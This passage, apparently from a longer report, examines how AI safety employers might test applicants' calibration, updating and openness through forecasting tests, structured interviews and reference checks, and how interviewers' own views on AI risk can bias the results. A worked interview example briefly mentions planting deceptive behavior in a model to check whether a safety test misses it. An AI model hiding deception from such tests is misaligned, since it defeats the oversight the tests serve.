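The larger group gave a similar result. When Merkle and colleagues scored those participants with a formula based only on the first 170 people, the correlation between test scores and later accuracy was about 0.67. This matters because a formula often predicts better on the data used to create it than on new data.

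Merkle and colleagues then developed an adaptive version. Everyone starts with the test that is most informative about an average person. After each test, a computer estimates the person's skill and chooses the remaining test that would be most informative about someone at that level. They simulated this with the answers of 146 people who had already taken all the tests. The first test alone correlated above 0.5 with forecasting accuracy, and testing beyond about an hour added little. The computer also chose nearly the same order for everyone, so an employer could use a fixed order and lose very little.

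These tests reveal more about people with low scores than about people with high ones, which is a drawback for AI safety organizations. They would be good at identifying applicants who can't reason with probabilities, but few such people reach the later stages of hiring at a research organization. An employer choosing between five strong finalists would learn much less from them.

The two tests closest to measuring a disposition, impossible questions and calibration on general knowledge, did worst. Their scores provided so little information that Merkle and colleagues left both out of the adaptive version. This doesn't show that calibration is unimportant, because their model sums up each person's skill in a single number, and they acknowledge that a test which adds little to that number may still measure a particular aspect of forecasting. A short calibration test is also very noisy, as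 the 20-question example shows, and noise alone would make a valid measure look uninformative.

The same data suggest that calibration and updating aren't closely related. Among the 170 people, calibration on general knowledge correlated at 0.18 with the easy updating task and 0.27 with the hard one. Noise makes these correlations smaller than the true ones, but an employer that wants both qualities should probably test for each.

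### Reasoning ability and reasoning habits

A high score on these tests partly reflects general intelligence. One of the six tests in the 17-minute set is a vocabulary test, which doesn't measure updating. Scores on the updating tasks correlated at 0.45 and 0.48 with scores on a visual pattern test similar to those in IQ tests. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared forecasters' traits, measured beforehand, across two seasons of a forecasting tournament and found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy.

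*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that Bayesian reasoning and sensitivity to base rates helped predict forecasting accuracy even after accounting for traditional measures of general intelligence. The evidence is weaker for broader tests of rationality. In *Rationality, superforecasting, and other psychometrics*, Leech, Yagudin and Grilo (2023) reviewed a test with about 20 parts that covers many common errors of judgment. Its scores correlated at 0.695 with a measure similar to IQ, so the two share almost half their variance. They found no evidence that the test predicts important outcomes better than IQ does.

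Both kinds of test measure ability, whereas a disposition is what people tend to do with that ability. Leech and colleagues draw on a distinction between how people perform when told to do their best (optimal performance) and how they perform otherwise (typical performance). An applicant taking a test knows to think carefully about probability. Owen could calculate the right answer for every chip and still take his views on AI from someone else, and Colin could refuse to read a page about AI risk even if he got the highest score.

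A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. Someone who tries hard and still can't work out what a red chip implies is unlikely to handle subtler evidence well at work, but someone who can work it out may not make the effort there. An employer that already measures reasoning ability another way, as GovAI does with its abstract reasoning test, would also learn less from adding these tests than the correlations suggest.

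### Carrying calibration into other subjects

Employers that test calibration with trivia hope the results will hold for judgments about AI. Leech and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.39 between people's calibration inside and outside their specialty. If that is right, the better calibrated of two people in one area would also be better calibrated in the other about 63% of the time. Some calibration therefore carries over, but an engineer who is well calibrated on trivia could easily be overconfident about neural networks.

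The forecasting questions are closer to real work than trivia questions are, and they cover a range of subjects. But they involve numbers such as exchange rates, which have long records to extrapolate from, while AI catastrophe has no such record. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, people's accuracy on questions whose outcomes were known was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk, so there is little reason to think that a forecasting test would favor either Ruth or Farida.

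An employer could ask applicants to forecast the answers to questions about AI that will be settled within weeks, such as how a new model will score on a certain benchmark. These questions would be closer to the job, but they would also reward people who follow AI news. A specialist from another field might do badly because of gaps that a month of reading would fill. The outcomes would also all depend on how fast AI progressed that month, so twenty questions may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

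### What an hour of training does

People can learn to get better scores. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a training module of less than an hour in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. People who received the training had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than a control group's. An improvement of that size would close between a quarter and half of the gap between the overconfident weather forecaster, who scored 0.192, and the calibrated forecaster who sorts the days in the same way.

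An organization that values calibration can teach some of it instead of rejecting people who lack it. But because calibration improves with practice, test scores are harder to interpret. Members of communities where people make bets and track their predictions for fun will have had a lot of practice, and these communities overlap with the ones that worry about AI risk. A calibration test could therefore favor applicants who share the field's views, even if no question mentions AI.

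An employer could reduce this advantage by giving all applicants the same short training before the test. Some of the advantage would remain, because Chang and colleagues found that practice also improved accuracy a great deal. But good calibration that comes from practice is still valuable to the employer if it carries over into the applicant's work.

### Which employers use such tests

Trading firms probably come closest to testing these skills routinely. Their interviews often include a market-making game, in which the applicant names a price at which they would buy something of unknown value, such as a ticket that pays one dollar for every bridge in Paris, and a higher price at which they would sell it. The interviewer then chooses whether to buy or sell at those prices. An applicant who is unsure should leave a wide gap between the two prices, because a narrow gap is more likely to miss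 the true value and lose money. If the interviewer keeps buying, the applicant should suspect that the prices are too low and raise them. The game tests both calibration and updating within a few minutes, but it has the same problem as any short test. Trading firms also have the advantage that they can compare the results with how much money people later make.

None of the eleven AI safety organizations described earlier mentions the Forecasting Proficiency Test or anything like the trading game. The 20-minute tests that MATS and GovAI give are closer to the cognitive tasks that Merkle and colleagues used, and they may predict forecasting accuracy just as well. Either organization could find out by asking the people it accepts to make forecasts.

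The Atlas Fellowship, a program for ambitious young people, paid for the review by Leech and colleagues because it wanted better ways to find talent. The reviewers suggest calibration games, and competitions in which a panel of superforecasters answers the same questions as the applicants. The employer can then score applicants by how close they come to the panel, without waiting for outcomes. Such panels are usually accurate, but if the questions are about AI risk, the method screens for beliefs. Farida would come close to the superforecasters of 2022, and Ruth would lose points for disagreeing with them.

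### AI help on unsupervised tests

As of late 2026, AI systems forecast about as well as the best people, so an applicant without much skill can use one to get an excellent score on a take-home forecasting test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Epoch AI explains that the questions on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark for AI forecasting, are about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so a model can't have memorized the answers.

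*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. It points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers. It adds that an AI system may simply be copying prediction markets. In an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

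In a more recent contest, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared fresh forecasts from ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with those of a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system.

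The objections to the benchmark don't help an employer much, because an applicant can copy a market price too and needs to beat only the other applicants, not the best human team. The cognitive tasks would be even easier for AI models than the forecasts, since a denominator-neglect question is simple arithmetic. MATS has already had this problem with its research-taste test.

Coefficient Giving said in February 2026 that large language models had also made writing skills harder to assess in work tests. It was putting extra effort into testing things that models can't easily replicate, "like strong judgment in complex situations", and was experimenting with video. But forecasting is a form of judgment in complex situations, and AI systems have caught up with people at it. An employer that designs a test around whatever models do badly may have to redesign it every few months.

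The obvious solution is to supervise the test, either in person or on a computer the employer controls. This is more practical for a one-hour test than for Coefficient Giving's work tests, which may take five hours. Supervision costs money and would exclude some applicants who can't travel, so an employer would probably save it for finalists, the group that the cognitive tests distinguish least well.

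The employer could instead let everyone use AI and measure whether they improve on its forecasts. This is closer to the job, since top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). But the improvements are likely to be small, which would make the sample-size problem worse. An applicant who could improve on the AI's forecast 55% of the time would be a valuable colleague, but would typically beat the AI on only 11 questions in a 20-question test. Someone who changed the forecasts at random, with an even chance of improving each one, would do at least that well 41% of the time.

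## Interviews as a way to judge how an applicant reasons

A live interview makes it harder for applicants to pass off an AI system's answers as their own, and it is more flexible than a fixed test. An interviewer who hears Farida say 1% can ask which step of the argument she doubts, raise an objection and see how she responds. But the result is the interviewer's opinion, so it depends partly on who the interviewer is.

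### How far interviewers agree

*Employment Interview Reliability*, a meta-analysis of 125 reliability estimates with a total sample of 32,428, found a mean reliability of 0.74 when interviewers sat on the same panel but only 0.44 when they held separate interviews. Two interviewers assessing the same two applicants would prefer the same one about 77% of the time at a reliability of 0.74 and about 65% of the time at 0.44, compared with 50% by chance.

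The panel figure overstates reliability because everyone on a panel hears the same answers. If Ruth slept badly or misunderstood a question, the panelists will all mark her down, and their agreement will look like accuracy. An employer needs to know whether a different interviewer on a different day would have reached the same verdict, and the lower figure better reflects that.

Averaging the ratings from several separate interviews makes them much more reliable. With four interviewers, the reliability of the average would be 4 × 0.44 / (1 + 3 × 0.44), or about 0.76, compared with 0.44 for a single interviewer. This only works if the interviewers write down their ratings before they talk to each other.

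### What a structured interview predicts

In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions, and interviewers score each answer with a guide that describes good and poor answers. In an unstructured one, interviewers ask whatever seems interesting and form an overall impression. Reviews of the research have consistently found that structured interviews predict job performance better, though by varying amounts (Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, 2012).

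For years, employers relied on Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 estimates of how strongly selection methods correlate with job performance, known as their validity. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021) that most of these estimates were too high. Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* lists the old and new figures.

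| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | How often the higher scorer of two would do the job better (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

The dispute is about an upward correction that researchers make to the correlation between interview scores and job performance. If an employer hires only people who interviewed well, the scores of those hired vary less than the scores of all applicants, which shrinks the correlation. When an employer hires the better half of its applicants on one measure, the spread of scores among those hired is 60% of the spread among all applicants, and the usual correction multiplies the correlation by 1.67.

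But in about 80% of the studies, researchers tested current employees who had been hired some other way. These employees' scores usually vary at least 90% as much as applicants' scores. The large correction would raise an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.50, when it should rise to no more than about 0.33.

Oh, Le and Roth objected that scores can vary much less among current employees too. In a later article, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues agreed that this can happen, for example if the new measure correlates above 0.70 with the old one and the employer hired at most a tenth of its applicants. They think it implausible that the typical study was like that. Where they couldn't tell how much the scores had narrowed, they made no correction, so some of the revised figures may be too low. This affects the exact numbers more than the advantage of structured interviews, which earlier reviews also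 found.

How well interviews predict performance also varies a lot between workplaces, with a standard deviation of 0.19 for structured interviews and 0.16 for unstructured ones. If both distributions are bell curves, the unstructured interviews at one workplace would predict performance better than the structured interviews at another about 18% of the time.

### Job performance is not openness

None of these figures shows that interviewers can recognize openness or calibration. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a reply to Sackett and colleagues, repeats psychologists' long-accepted distinction between a method and the trait it is used to measure. An interview is a method, which one employer may use to find out whether applicants know statistics and another to find out whether they are patient with customers. The 0.42 figure is an average over interviews with many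 different aims.

An interview's correlation with job performance doesn't set useful limits on its correlation with openness. If interview scores correlate at 0.42 with job performance, and openness correlates at 0.20 with job performance, the correlation between the scores and openness could be anything from −0.81 to 0.97.

Interviews seem to measure something besides intelligence. Schmidt and Hunter's summary put the correlation with cognitive ability at 0.30 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones, so interview scores and cognitive ability share at most about a seventh of their variance. *Revisiting Interview–Cognitive Ability Relationships* (Berry, Sackett and Landers, 2007) found lower correlations than earlier meta-analyses, partly because it excluded studies in which interviewers might have seen applicants' test scores. The rest of the variance in interview scores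 could reflect job knowledge, diligence, charm or a willingness to change one's mind.

Sackett and colleagues found that methods which sample the work itself tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits. This suggests that an interviewer would learn more about whether Farida updates her beliefs by giving her a surprising result and asking for a new estimate than by asking her whether she is open-minded.

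### Why agreement looks like good reasoning

People find reasoning more convincing when they like its conclusion. In *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983), Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from premises. One valid argument was that no nutritional things are inexpensive and some vitamin tablets are inexpensive, so some vitamin tablets are not nutritional.

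| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% accepted | 56% accepted |
| Invalid argument | 71% accepted | 10% accepted |

People accepted bad arguments for believable conclusions more often than good arguments for unbelievable ones, even though the task was to judge only the logic.

The same problem arises when people judge evidence. For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 students, half for the death penalty and half against it. Each student read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighboring states. The researchers varied which method went with which result among the students, so that neither side could prefer a study just because its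 method was better. Each side still thought the study that supported its view was better conducted and more convincing.

Even experts tend to judge reasoning more favorably when they agree with its conclusion. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviorist psychology versions of a paper with identical methods but different results. The reviewers rated the methods more highly when the results supported the behaviorist view. An AI safety researcher who grades an applicant's argument about AI is in much the same position as these reviewers.

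None of these experiments involved a job interview about AI risk, so we don't know how large the effect would be in one. But even a modest effect would matter. Suppose half of an employer's applicants share the interviewers' view of AI risk and half don't, and both halves reason equally well. Suppose also that the interviewers unknowingly score those who agree with them half a standard deviation too high on reasoning, and that the employer passes the top tenth. About 14% of the applicants who agree would pass, compared with 6% of those who don't, so 71% of the successful applicants would share the interviewers' view.

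Interviewers search harder for gaps in arguments they reject, and this would unintentionally turn a screen for how applicants reason into a screen for what they believe. An interviewer would write "overlooks how a system could evade monitoring" on Farida's form and "clear grasp of the main risks" on Ruth's. Both comments might be true, but nobody would have looked for the gap in Ruth's argument.

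Checking whether interviewers agree wouldn't expose the problem, because interviewers who share a bias agree more. In the example, the correlation between separate interviewers' ratings would rise from 0.44 to about 0.47 while the ratings became less valid. Choosing open-minded interviewers may not help much either, since people who score high on open-mindedness questionnaires show about as much myside bias as anyone else.

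Pairing interviewers who disagree about AI risk would help more. If one is inclined to favor Ruth and the other to favor Farida by the same amount, their biases cancel when their ratings are averaged. An employer whose staff all agree about AI risk would have to borrow an interviewer from elsewhere.

An employer can also test its graders for bias. It could take a written answer, write a second version in which equally good reasons lead to the opposite conclusion, and give each grader one version at random. It would need about 63 gradings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of half a standard deviation. That is too many for a small nonprofit in one hiring round, but several organizations could share the work. The hard part is making the reasoning equally good in both versions, and people with different views should agree that it is before anyone uses them.

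### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic interviews applicants about their values, which shows how these problems can arise in practice. Little of what outsiders know about the interview comes from the company. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said in a video that Anthropic has had a culture interview "since day one". The company tells applicants for non-technical jobs that it wants to understand how they think through problems and what draws them to the work. It does not give feedback on interviews.

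Boris Cherny, a manager at Anthropic, has described something close to openness to updating. Burleigh (2026), in *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for*, reports that he wants "empiricists" who will throw out a brilliant idea when a customer shows them it is wrong. Cherny was talking about building products, where customers give feedback quickly, not about the culture interview.

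Most details of the questions come from unnamed sources. In August 2026, Axios' *Scoop* reported that an employee nominated for the task conducts the interview and asks applicants about a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant recalled also being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up on AI because of safety concerns and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions but not a full script, which Axios notes could explain the difference. Two former employees said the share-price question was not always part of the interview, and anonymous posts suggest that applicants were being asked it by 2025.

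The hypothetical loss in the question involves real money. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* that after Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the offer price. A new employee would presumably have much less than early employees. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has also written that the company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

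The share-price question is mainly about values and conduct, so it doesn't have to favor either Ruth or Farida. But Owen could say yes immediately, while Farida might ask what evidence had led to the decision before saying how she felt about it. One interviewer could take her question as careful reasoning and another as reluctance to put safety first.

"How would you feel?" also combines two questions: how the applicant would feel about the decision and whether they would support it. A person can be miserable about losing a fortune and still support the decision. An anonymous writer on the workplace site Blind, quoted by Axios, described answering that they wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," they wrote. One applicant's impression is weak evidence, but if it was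 right, being candid hurt their chances. An interviewer could avoid this by asking whether the applicant would support the decision and what they would need to know first.

If interviewers do vary the wording, applicants become harder to compare. Someone who hears about a small loss of revenue gets an easier question than someone who hears about a total collapse, and an interviewer may not allow for that. But an interviewer with a full script couldn't follow up on an unexpected answer, and applicants could learn the script. None of these accounts says whether Anthropic's interviewers use a scoring guide, which might make up for some of the variation.

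The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews to see how candidates actually*, drawing on reporting by Bloomberg Businessweek, says Anthropic expects applicants to think critically about the company itself, and that failing the culture interview practically ends their chances. A reporter told Bloomberg's television channel that interviewers want people who will push back, but that they also have a very defined sense of their own culture and look for people who fit it. An applicant who thinks Anthropic should publish more of its safety tests would probably meet both expectations, but it is harder to predict what would happen to one who thinks the company exaggerates the danger.

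### Coaching and the rule against AI help

Applicants can pay for coaching on how to voice criticism in an interview. IGotAnOffer, a coaching firm, describes the culture interview as lasting 45 minutes and says applicants "must also show a healthy degree of skepticism" and shouldn't simply echo the company's mission. Exponent, another coaching firm, tells them to expect questions about safety, moral conflicts at work and reflecting on mistakes without ego. Both firms have a commercial interest in making the interview sound difficult, but because of their advice, interviewers can no longer assume that a skeptical applicant would be skeptical without coaching.

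The Decoder reports that some applicants spend an average of $4,600 on coaching, and that current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic provide it anonymously. The average covers only those who pay, so it doesn't show how common coaching is. Aline Lerner, who runs a preparation company, gave the example of spending a few thousand dollars to raise one's salary by $200,000. With that salary increase, $4,600 of coaching would, on average, pay for itself within a year if it improved the chance of an offer by 2.3 percentage points.

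Anthropic forbids applicants to use AI in live interviews unless it says otherwise, because it wants to see how people think through problems in real time (*How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, 2025). The company had earlier told applicants not to use AI on key application questions either. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that this was because it was looking for signals of what applicants valued. The 2025 guidance lets applicants write a first draft and then have Claude, the company's AI model, refine it.

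The same guidance encourages applicants to practice their answers with Claude. This makes preparation fairer, because people who can't afford $4,600 can rehearse too. It also means an applicant may arrive with an answer that Claude has criticized and improved twenty times. The rule keeps AI out of the conversation, as far as anyone can enforce it over a video call, but it gives an interviewer no way to judge how much of the thinking took place beforehand.

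### How well interviewers see through a performance

*Impression management* is the attempt to control how others see you. Some of it is honest, such as choosing your best example, and some is faking. In *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (Levashina and Campion, 2007), more than 90% of the students surveyed admitted to some faking in job interviews, counting mild exaggeration. Between 28% and 75% admitted to kinds closer to lying.

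Interviewers can't count on noticing when an applicant lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of many experiments and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Most of those experiments weren't job interviews, but interviewers rarely learn afterwards who lied to them, so they have little chance to get better at spotting lies.

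*What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2009), a meta-analysis by Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi, found that self-presentation affects interview ratings more than it predicts job performance, and that its effect on ratings is especially strong in unstructured interviews. This is a good reason to use fixed questions and a scoring guide. But structured interviews may still favor coached candidates. Maurer, Solamon and Troxtel (1998) studied such interviews for promotion in police and fire departments, and found that candidates who had attended a coaching session tended to score higher.

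Coaching can be useful to the employer when it teaches a shy applicant to organize her thoughts and give relevant examples, because this may help her show what she can do. How an applicant learned the answer hardly matters for a knowledge question, but it matters a great deal for a question about values or openness, because a coach can teach applicants to express attitudes they don't have. Josh Millet, whose company sells hiring assessments, argues in The State of AI that shared values predict who stays and who speaks up even when doing so hurts them. Even if he is right, the prediction holds only if applicants have the values they describe.

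### A question about a changed mind

Consider how an employer might apply this research to openness. Every applicant gets the same question:

*Tell me about a time when you met important evidence about something you believed at work. What did you believe, and how sure were you? What was the evidence, and how sure were you afterwards? What would make you reconsider now?*

The wording doesn't require a change of mind, so someone who rightly changed their view only a little can score as well as someone who changed it dramatically. Interviewers score the answer on four criteria, with up to two marks for each.

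| Part of the answer | 0 marks | 1 mark | 2 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting view | Vague | A clear claim | A clear claim, with how sure they were |
| Evidence | None, or an unexplained appeal to someone's opinion | Relevant evidence | Explains why it would be likelier if one view were true than if the other were |
| Size of change | No connection to the evidence | Right direction, but no reason for the amount | Explains why they moved that far and no further |
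| What would change it again | Nothing, or no answer | A general kind of evidence | A specific finding |

Ruth says she once thought there was a 20% chance that a safety test had a serious blind spot. Then a colleague hid some deceptive behavior in a model, and the test missed it. She judged a miss four times as likely if the blind spot existed than if it didn't, so her odds went from 1:4 to 4:4, or 50%. She would lower her estimate if the test caught the same behavior in three other models.

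Farida had worked with the same test and was 60% sure that it had a blind spot. She found a bug in the experiment, and when she fixed it, the test detected the deception. She judged this result a third as likely if the test had a blind spot as if it didn't, so her odds fell from 3:2 to 1:2, or about 33%. She would raise her estimate again if the test missed a subtler kind of deception.

Ruth became more worried and Farida less, but both get eight marks. A grader who dislikes one of the conclusions would have to say which mark the applicant didn't earn, which is harder than giving a low overall score. The grader's own views can still affect the marks, because someone has to judge whether "four times as likely" was reasonable, and a skeptic might think it was too high.

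Owen says he raised his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 30% when a researcher he admires did the same. He gets two marks for a clear starting view and none for the rest of his answer. He could earn more by explaining why the researcher's change of mind was good evidence, since deference loses marks under the guide only when it is unexplained.

Now suppose Owen buys some coaching or spends an evening with a chatbot, and comes back with an invented story. In it, he was 70% sure that more training data would fix a fault in a model. An experiment gave a result half as likely if he was right as if he was wrong, so he lowered his estimate to 54%. He can name a finding that would raise it again, and he also gets eight marks.

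An interviewer can make this harder by asking a follow-up that nobody could rehearse, such as "Suppose you learned that the experiment used only twelve examples. What would your estimate be?" Such a small experiment is weaker evidence, so Owen should move part of the way back toward 70%. If he has only memorized a story, he may get stuck or defend 54%, the answer he prepared. A coach can teach this too, but by the time Owen can handle any follow-up, he has learned how to update. The interviewer still won't know whether he does it when nobody is scoring him.

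If an interview question is about something other than AI risk, graders have less reason to favor a particular conclusion. But a good answer about a software bug may not show how an applicant would treat evidence about human extinction. An employer could ask one question of each kind and check whether graders' own views on AI risk predict the marks they give on the AI risk question.

One answer is also a small sample. If marks on two such questions correlated at 0.30, the average mark on four questions would have a reliability of about 0.63, similar to that of the short open-mindedness questionnaire. Four questions with follow-ups would probably fill an interview.

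### What colleagues can add

Interviewers see applicants at their most prepared, while a former colleague has seen what an applicant did on an ordinary day when a result came out wrong, which is better evidence of how the applicant tends to behave. The colleague may also know things that applicants can't judge about themselves, such as whether people were afraid to tell them they were mistaken.

An employer can ask references for episodes, just as it asks applicants. It can ask when the applicant last turned out to be wrong about something important, how long she took to say so, and whether she ever reported a result that her team didn't want to hear. These questions are better than "Is she open-minded?", which invites a yes. References should answer before they learn what the applicant said. If Farida's old manager independently describes the bug in the experiment, she is much less likely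 to have invented the story. If the manager has never heard of it, that is weaker evidence against her, because people change their minds about many things without telling their managers.

References also have weaknesses. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary reported a correlation of 0.26 between reference checks and job performance, so the better-recommended of two people would do the job better about 58% of the time. Applicants usually choose people who like them as references, and some employers confirm only job titles and dates.

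References can also reintroduce screening for beliefs. A manager who is very worried about AI may remember Farida's objections as stubbornness and Owen's agreement as good judgment. The employer should therefore ask what Farida said and did and, where possible, also speak to someone who took her side.
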